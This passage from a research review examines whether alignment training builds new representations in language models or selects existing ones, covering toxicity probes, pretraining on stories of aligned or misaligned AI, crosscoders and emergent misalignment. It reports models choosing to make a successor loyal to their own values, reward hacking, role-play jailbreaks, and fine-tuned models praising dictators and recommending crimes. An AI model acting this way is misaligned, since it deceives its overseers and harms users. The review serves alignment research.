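where each v is a direction of length 1. This is the concept's largest cosine similarity with any other concept, ignoring the sign. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on filtered text should be harder to steer away from toxicity without disturbing something else.

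Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous and often abusive forum. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They fitted a toxicity probe to each attention head. With 25% 4chan, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

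The effect on steering was much larger. The table gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in response to one set of prompts, along with the models' next-token loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the intervention did more damage.

| Training text | Intervention | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Filtered web text | Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
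| Filtered web text | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| Filtered web text | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| With 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |

On the first set of prompts, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the filtered one, and did far less damage. On the second set, weak steering left the 4chan model more toxic than strong steering left the filtered one (20.1 against 13.3), but the 4chan model was less toxic when both were steered at equal strength. The 4chan data hardly helped when the models were trained on demonstrations, with toxicity on the first set at 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the filtered one. Steering became less effective as the share of 4chan data in pretraining rose above 10%.

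Li and colleagues kept the amount of filtered text constant, so the models trained with 4chan posts also saw more text in total. Those posts differ from the filtered text in slang and informality as well as abuse. Comparing these models with one trained on the same number of posts from a well-moderated forum would show how much of the benefit comes from toxicity. The probes also worked on the model trained without 4chan posts, so the experiment is about how a concept becomes sharper rather than how it first forms.

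*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing too much harmful text can make a model less safe. The study trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were trained on a mixture that included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful prompts.

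Linear probes separated safe from harmful web pages better when the model switched to the changed text earlier in pretraining. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the timing, but models that switched earlier also trained on more of the changed text. The probes separated the pages best in models for which the researchers had inserted a special tag into harmful passages. The tag is a label, even though the model learns it by ordinary next-token prediction, so the best representation of harm in this study came from training very close to explicit supervision.

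### Descriptions of AI systems

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model predict that an AI assistant will behave that way. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

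In each test question, the model was told that it was an AI assistant and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

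| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% could come from models with no consistent preference, or from strong preferences that cancel out across questions. The documents about aligned AI had a much clearer effect, which extended to situations those documents did not cover. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so some of that transfer could reflect a shared style in the wording of the good options. Questions written by people would be a stronger test.

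Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which consisted of training on demonstrations followed by DPO. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the 4chan result. But the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, not deception or power-seeking, so training aimed at the tested behaviors might have erased more of the difference between the models. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which was too much compute for the researchers to repeat any of them with a different random seed.

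The timing of the documents mattered little. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread throughout. This suggests that the documents act more like early post-training than like material from which a model slowly builds a concept. The tests measured only choices, and a model could switch to the aligned action without changing how it represents deception. Probing the four models, which Tice and colleagues have released, would show whether that representation changed.

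Later results are mixed. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that documents describing language models as frequent reward hackers made a model hack more, while documents saying the opposite made it hack less. Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misaligned more broadly, have been less successful. Tice and colleagues report that their documents did not prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to stop misalignment from spreading out of reward hacking by first fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents. Misalignment was above the baseline whether ordinary text made up 50%, 90% or 99% of the mixture. That experiment changed a finished model's beliefs rather than its pretraining, so it is only indirect evidence against the method.

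*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset for more control. When the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the rate at which misalignment later spread stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest task, but roughly doubled on the hardest, from about 7% to 15%. Pretraining text may therefore matter most for behavior that a model has not learned well.

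### Labels that people write into text

Some researchers would say that none of these models learned without labels. A film review may end with "one star". In predicting "one", the model minimizes

−log p("one" | the review),

which is the same penalty that a classifier trained on labeled reviews would minimize. Novels say that a character lied, moderators explain why they deleted an abusive post, and fact-checkers call claims false. Language pretraining therefore contains a good deal of supervised learning, mixed in with everything else.

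This supervision differs from an annotated dataset because nobody chose the examples to teach a concept or checked that the labels were consistent. For example, people call each other liars when they merely disagree. Most lies in novels and false claims on websites have no label nearby. Models can also learn distinctions that the text never names, as with the sentiment neuron and the types of encyclopedia author described earlier.

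The claim is too strong as a general account of pretraining, but it is a serious problem for any concept that people often name. Researchers could test it by deleting the names and keeping the events. For lying, they would remove sentences containing words such as "lie", "deceive" and "dishonest" but keep the stories in which characters say things they know are false. If a probe for lying still worked on a model trained on this text, the model would have learned the concept from the pattern of events. No study seems to have done this. Existing filters remove whole subjects, so they remove the labels and the events together.

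### Assistant transcripts in pretraining data

Recent web text also contains the output of earlier chatbots, which is closer still to alignment training. The clearest sign is the reply in which the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model called itself an AI assistant made by Anthropic. The model could have taken the company's name from the question, but it had evidently learned how such an assistant talks. Some developers add this material deliberately. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data explicitly includes instruction data.

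*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts stock phrases in several datasets. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which dates from before assistant transcripts were common. Dolma, a newer dataset, is used as a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining data. The last column covers the demonstrations used in OLMo 2's post-training. All figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Demonstrations |
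|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

Šekrst then sampled text from small base models throughout their training. Pythia-410M produced a first-person reference to being an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, all of them accidental. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model did so more often, but 74% of these references came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Its rate stopped growing early in a four-trillion-token run and ended at 1.8%. The rate rose to 31.1% after training on demonstrations, but fell to 7.1% when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn.

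The number of examples doesn't explain this jump very well, because by these rates "as an AI language model" occurs about 700 times in all of Dolma and about 1,700 times in the demonstrations. But the demonstrations contain only about 0.65 billion tokens, come last in training, and put the phrase in the assistant's own turn. A base model can thus learn from scattered transcripts how an AI assistant talks without usually talking that way itself. Both models are small and the counts cover only exact phrases, so larger models trained on newer data may have learned more.

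### Findings that survive older training text

Chatbot transcripts in pretraining text least affect the evidence from models trained before such transcripts were common. The truth probe that improved steadily during pretraining was fitted to Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile. BERT, whose representations of actions resemble people's moral judgments, dates from 2018. Neither result can depend on ChatGPT, although both models were trained on plenty of text in which people call things false or wrong.

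Models also still refuse some harmful requests when their pretraining text predates ChatGPT, as LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B did. The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused only 3% of harmless requests, so they weren't simply refusing at random. Ordinary text must therefore be enough to teach a model that people who offer help sometimes decline. A newer base model may have learned to refuse in another way, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of what unlabeled text teaches.

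The same doubt applies to the Assistant Axis, which already had a related meaning in the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Those models may have been trained on many assistant transcripts. However, steering them toward the Assistant produced more therapist and consultant roles, which suggests that part of the axis comes from older human roles. The 18 base models that separated harmful from harmless requests are also recent, so some of that separation could come from training on refusals. Repeating the test on Pythia, with requests from several sources, would take little compute.

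Researchers have begun to train models on much older text. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and raises the question of how much of what we know about language models is really about the web. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Citing talkie's developers, they note that talkie can name the US president of 1936, so its training data must include some later text.

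No probes for truth, deception or harm on these models seem to be available yet. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) is the closest work, but it asked people to predict talkie's moral verdicts and did not examine its activations. A positive result from a probe would be more informative than a negative one, because the historical models are weak. On an easy set of science questions, the 1913 model scored 43%, while a modern base model with about half as many parameters scored 77%. A positive result would rule out chatbot transcripts as the source of a concept, but not labels in general, because the 1913 model's training text includes trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where people decided who had lied and who had done harm.

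## Does alignment training build new representations or select existing ones?

Alignment training mostly reuses representations that a model learned in pretraining. Researchers have also found features that seem to exist only after post-training, many of them related to refusal or to the assistant's role, but nobody knows how many there are. Current tools have mislabeled some pretraining features as new, and they probably miss some that are new. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary post-training, so these findings may not apply to models that go through long reinforcement learning.

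### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 example answers. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches them which formats to use with people. Others found support for the hypothesis by training add-ons with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, or by writing a careful prompt and changing no parameters.

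The hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by asking how short a program can be if it has access to the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given the model θ, scores at least δ on task T.

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers built programs out of compressed prompts, training examples or weight changes and measured their lengths. With a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of text, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2% of a set of grade-school math problems. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study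 solved 2.6% to 29.6%.

A program this short couldn't even specify one arbitrary direction in the model's activations, which would take a few thousand numbers at 8 bits each, or tens of thousands of bits. Most of what the task requires must already be in the model. But the program's length limits only how much information it adds. Training on a few examples, which also take up little space, could still give the model a direction it did not have before.

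Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that scores on math, coding and multi-step reasoning keep rising with the number of training examples. They also found that post-training can improve a model's ability to use new knowledge, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a good score on a task may require little information even if the best score requires a great deal. They set no threshold for a good score or a short program, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree. Their own results also show a limit, since no program they tried took the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, above 58.4% on the math problems, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%.

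None of these tasks concerns safety, but *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) includes some that do. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when researchers change only its output layer, which converts the final activations into token probabilities. This change was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still fell short of the aligned model on math and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A new output layer can only reweight what the final activations already contain, so the safety result fits the earlier evidence that base models can usually recognize harmful requests before they learn to refuse them reliably.

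### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe the selection view in terms of characters instead of formats. In their view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

Some odd behavior fits this account. When explaining why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The researchers think post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged this goal. But the phrase called for a secret, so the result shows that the model knew the stereotype but doesn't show that its usual behavior depends on it.

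They also give a reason to expect reuse. A base model can already imitate people with many different goals, and post-training pushes it toward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Training can probably adjust this ability more easily than it can build a second one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs.

In the strictest version of the view, a post-trained model still only predicts text, with revised expectations about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong. In one test, a user tells the model it will get a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds across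 many such prompts. The model was writing the user's words, so a change in the Assistant's character doesn't explain the preference by itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, which is possible but makes the view harder to refute.

The claim that training selects an existing persona is also different from the claim that it selects existing representations. A model could learn new features to portray a type of character found in its pretraining text more accurately, or combine existing features into a character that appears nowhere in that text.

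### What the reward formula implies

Preference training usually rewards good replies while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π0 be the starting model, π the trained one, x the prompt, y the reply and r the reward. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0),

where KL is the average of log(π/π0) over the trained model's replies, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Bhalla and colleagues use the known solution,

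π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

To see why this is the optimum, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all replies. Substituting log π0 = log π\* − r/β + log Z turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a base model refuses 21% of harmful requests, as Llama-3.1-8B did, and a refusal gets a reward of 1 while any other reply gets 0. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of refusals by exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and leaves the weight of other replies unchanged. Refusals then have weight 0.21 × 148.4 ≈ 31.2 and other replies 0.79, so the trained model refuses 31.2 / (31.2 + 0.79) ≈ 97.5% of the time. The rate stays below 100% because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Always refusing would score 0.688 on the objective, compared with 0.693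 for the optimum.

The formula seems to support selection, since training only reweights replies the starting model could already give. If the base model gave blunt refusals twice as often as polite ones, so does the trained model. A reply with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real language models give every reply some probability, but it can be tiny. If the only rewarded reply started at one in a million, it would end at about one in 6,700 with these settings. Bhalla and colleagues had to allow for this when they taught models artificial traits, some of which the models did not show by default. They wrote each trait into 5% of the demonstrations before writing it into the preference data.

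However, the formula describes the probabilities of replies, not the computations behind them, so it doesn't prove that post-training reuses old representations. A model could reach 97.5% by connecting an existing representation of harm to refusal or by building a new detector for harmful requests. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it doesn't cover training on demonstrations, which seems to do the most to establish refusal. Any post-trained model also fits the formula after the fact, because as long as both models give every reply some probability, defining the reward as β log(π/π0) makes the trained model the optimum. The formula therefore rules something out only when one knows the reward independently.

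Attempts to divide a model's internal activity into old and new parts have a similar problem. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) subtracts what a pretrained layer would have produced from what the fine-tuned layer produces on the same input, and calls the remainder the fine-tuning component. This component affects behavior. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. But the subtraction works for any fine-tuned model, and it leaves a remainder even when fine-tuning has only strengthened an existing feature. The remainder therefore measures how much a layer changed, but doesn't show whether the layer now represents anything new.

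### Rebuilding chat models from old features

Sparse autoencoders give a more direct test because they let researchers compare many thousands of features at once. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one autoencoder on a middle layer of the base model Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. The table shows how well each autoencoder rebuilt both models' activations on general text. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

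| Autoencoder trained on | Activations from | Variance explained | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Base model | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 60.9% | 0.10 |

The base model's autoencoder explained about 8 percentage points less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own autoencoder did, and it harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more. The chat model's autoencoder transferred less well to the base model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if post-training had kept all the old features and added many new ones.

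Fewer than 1% of tokens had unusually large activations that neither autoencoder could reconstruct in the other model, so the researchers had to exclude them. Transfer also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Base autoencoders performed 7% to 9% worse on chat models processing conversations than on base models processing web text. Most of that loss came from switching from web text to conversations, which lowered performance by about 5% even on the base model. Switching to the chat model lowered it by another 2% to 3%. Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

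Lieberum and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) also found that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B harmed the chat version's predictions almost as little as one trained on the chat version, though it compared less favorably on the variance measure. They suggest that fine-tuning reweights old features and adds some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. Such features could still matter for safety, because a feature that triggers refusal may be relevant in only one conversation out of a thousand.

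Transfer is useful in practice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model and used it to study post-trained versions. But a good overall reconstruction doesn't show that a base-model feature still plays the same role after post-training. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They combined the 64 base features that became most active on harmful requests in the chat model to approximate that model's refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the actual direction, so it accounts for only about 26% of the actual direction's squared length.

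Even so, removing this partial copy from the chat model cut its rate of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real direction did. Adding the copy made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. When the researchers instead picked the 64 features that were most active on harmful requests in the base model, only 5 matched the features in the partial copy. The direction built from this second set produced refusals less than 5% of the time. So some of the directions behind refusal seem to have been available in the base model but became active on harmful requests only after post-training. The other 74% of the refusal direction could be new, or made of many weaker features that the base model already had.

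### Features found only after post-training

An autoencoder trained only on a base model has no reason to include features that the base model lacks. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models at once. Each feature j has a single activity fⱼ but a separate direction in each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat).

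If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. In early work, researchers interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these chat-only features were artifacts. The original method penalizes each feature by its activity times the combined length of its two directions. This can shrink a short direction to zero, so a feature that is only weaker in the base model looks absent from it. The penalty is also no higher when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The researchers tested how well each of the 3,176 chat-only features in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B helped to explain the base model's activations. Most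 were not specific to the chat model.

They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch and doesn't penalize length. It produced more features that passed the test, and these were easier to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Another responded when a user stated something false. Several responded to different grounds for refusal, including one that was active when a user said they disliked French people but not when a user asked about building a bomb. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features in this study were specific to the post-trained model.

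A small share of the features can still have a large effect. Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to a middle layer, added selected chat features to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The 1,588 features that differed most between the models removed 50% of the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones near the start of a reply. The next 1,588 removed 6%.

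These results are weaker evidence that training builds new features than they seem to be. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation in both models, so an old direction that becomes active in new situations can look like a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. Galichin and colleagues describe old features that start to respond to harmful requests, and in a crosscoder this change could appear as a set of new refusal features. One could check this by comparing each chat-only direction with the base model's own features on a wide range of text.

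Some of the features may also be new only because the chat format is new. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. A feature that marks the start of the assistant's turn could be new even if everything it connects to existed before chat training.

### Changes in how concepts group together

A concept need not correspond to a single direction. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped activations into clusters instead. They used 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and compared Llama-3.1-8B with successive stages of Tulu-3, an assistant trained from it. Their score depends on pairs of tokens:

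score = 1 − average of |s₁(i, j) − s₂(i, j)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are how similar the cluster memberships of tokens i and j are in the two models. The score stayed above 0.8 across all stages. Training on demonstrations caused the largest change. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, caused little, with a score of about 0.86 against the stage before it.

Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form in pretraining, but a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Their method typically left about 55% of tokens outside any cluster. If the other tokens each belonged to one of many small clusters, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.63 by chance. A score of 0.8 therefore indicates substantial agreement but leaves room for real changes. The comparison also used Wikipedia text, which gives an assistant little reason to use concepts such as refusal, so it could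 easily miss the features most relevant to safety.

Post-training may also rearrange concepts that the base model already has. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models by asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model's 35,000 answers were used to build a map of 128 objects, which was compared with a map based on people's judgments. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match. It also drew members of the same category together and pushed different categories apart. Instruction-tuned models had an advantage on emotion words as well.

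This looks like new structure, but the maps come from the models' answers, not their activations. A base model that sometimes misunderstands the question will give some random answers, which would blur its map even if its internal categories were as distinct as the assistant's. Building the maps from activations would help to distinguish new structure from noisy answers.

### What current tools may miss

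Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may favor reused features. The warning is worth taking seriously because researchers usually name a feature by reading the text that activates it, so a feature with no counterpart in human writing may look like noise.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders also tend to learn shared features, so it reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Qwen and Llama, it found a Qwen feature that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The two models had different pretraining, so these features need not come from alignment training. The same method could compare a base model with its post-trained version. Researchers would have to check the results as Minder and colleagues did, because features could appear in the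 reserved sections even if both models had them.

The crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B missed at least as much information about chat behavior as it captured. Adding all of its chat features removed 59% of the difference from the chat model's predictions over full replies. Transferring only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. That part could contain new representations, or it could reflect imprecise copies of old ones.

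### Does long reinforcement learning break the pattern?

Developers train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning can create abilities without pretraining. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without human examples. It is less clear how much new ability reinforcement learning creates when training starts from a capable base model.

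Some evidence suggests that reasoning models still rely heavily on what they inherit from earlier training. Ward and colleagues (2025, cited by Galichin and colleagues) found a direction in base models that causes backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Reasoning training amplified this direction. Guo and colleagues (2025, cited by Marks and colleagues) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. The small effect of reinforcement learning in Tulu-3 is also consistent with this, but that was the final stage of a conventional training process, so it is weak evidence about much longer runs.

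Evidence also suggests that later training can add abilities. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues, who fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. But chess puzzles are a narrow task, and a model can gain a new ability by recombining old features. Minder and colleagues report that their corrected crosscoder also worked better than the original on models tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. That result supports the method but doesn't show whether such training creates more new features than ordinary post-training.

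Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts. In the reward formula, raising that rate to one in two with a reward of 1 would require exp(1/β) to be about a million, or β ≈ 0.07. Training that began with shorter problems could raise the rate more gradually. If it increased the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, the model would complete the solution about 12% of the time. Because the base model could already produce each step but almost never the whole solution, one can reasonably describe the result as either selecting better steps or building a new ability. Both descriptions leave open whether the model needed new representations to choose the steps.

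Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make models less similar to their base versions. They also say, without having measured it, that their persona account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially. A better test would be to save copies of one model throughout a long reinforcement learning run and train a crosscoder on all of them. Researchers could then track how much of the change in behavior the base model's features explain, how much the new features explain, and how much remains in the reconstruction error. A growing error would be a warning sign even if the number of recognizable new features stayed small, because it would mean that the crosscoder was capturing less of what training had changed.

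## What does later fine-tuning reveal about what alignment changed?

If alignment training mostly selects among things a model could already do, a little further training should be able to select something else, and it can. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice can make a well-behaved assistant recommend crimes, and fewer than 200 good examples can largely reverse this. Researchers disagree about whether the bad examples bring out a villainous character the model learned in pretraining or simply weaken its alignment. The evidence suggests both happen. Models also realign faster the second time, so some effect of alignment training remains even after it no longer shows in their behavior.

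### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. After this training, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a larger set of 48.

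Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code, for instance to test a security scanner. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. What the answers imply about whoever is giving them seems to matter, since a programmer who adds a flaw on request is being helpful, while one who adds it unasked is careless or malicious.

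This contrast doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf repeated both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which gave no misaligned answers beforehand. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on flaws the user hadn't requested, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on flaws the user had requested.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and all of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number for each answer and can't describe a malicious character in any detail, so the model probably drew on one it already represented.

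### The toxic persona feature

The OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used their sparse autoencoder for the base model to measure how active each of 2.1 million features was on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning. They steered the model with 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

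The feature with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character when its direction was added, and subtracting that direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, too few to change the model's score on the misalignment test.

To interpret the feature, the researchers collected the web pages and conversations that activated it most. The web pages mostly quoted toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in many of the conversations a user told the model to play a character to get around its rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Since it responds to such characters in ordinary web text, the model most likely learned to represent them in pretraining, and training on bad advice made that representation active in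 the assistant's own answers.

However, no single character explains all of the behavior. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like a model steered with any one feature. The method is also biased toward finding that fine-tuning selects existing features, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can easily miss new ones.

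In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with one of them made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents often involved villains, domination and coercion, though some features responded to irony on almost any subject. The models' developers have not released their pretraining data, so these documents show only what kind of text could have taught the models these features.

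Training on the documents did not reliably misalign the models, even after a language model had cleaned up the documents and written a suitable user request for each. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. But when GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for 1,000 new requests and answers, training on these gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. The rate was 4.0% with requests and answers inspired by random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, the training text may need to look like an assistant's answers, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4o-mini's style.

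These four models had all been through post-training, so a feature that existed before the bad fine-tuning may not have come from pretraining. Nadaf acknowledges the same limit in a more direct experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in its activations to find a small group of persona directions. Adding these directions to the model without further fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, but also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. The removal result may therefore show only that a model has to learn something from bad data before the data can misalign it.

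### Predicting the effect of training data

If fine-tuning strengthens traits that a model already represents, researchers should be able to predict its effects from the training data. Chen and colleagues tried this in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). Their method takes a description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (insincere flattery), and automatically generates prompts that bring out either the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average activations for responses that show the trait minus its average activations for responses that show the opposite.

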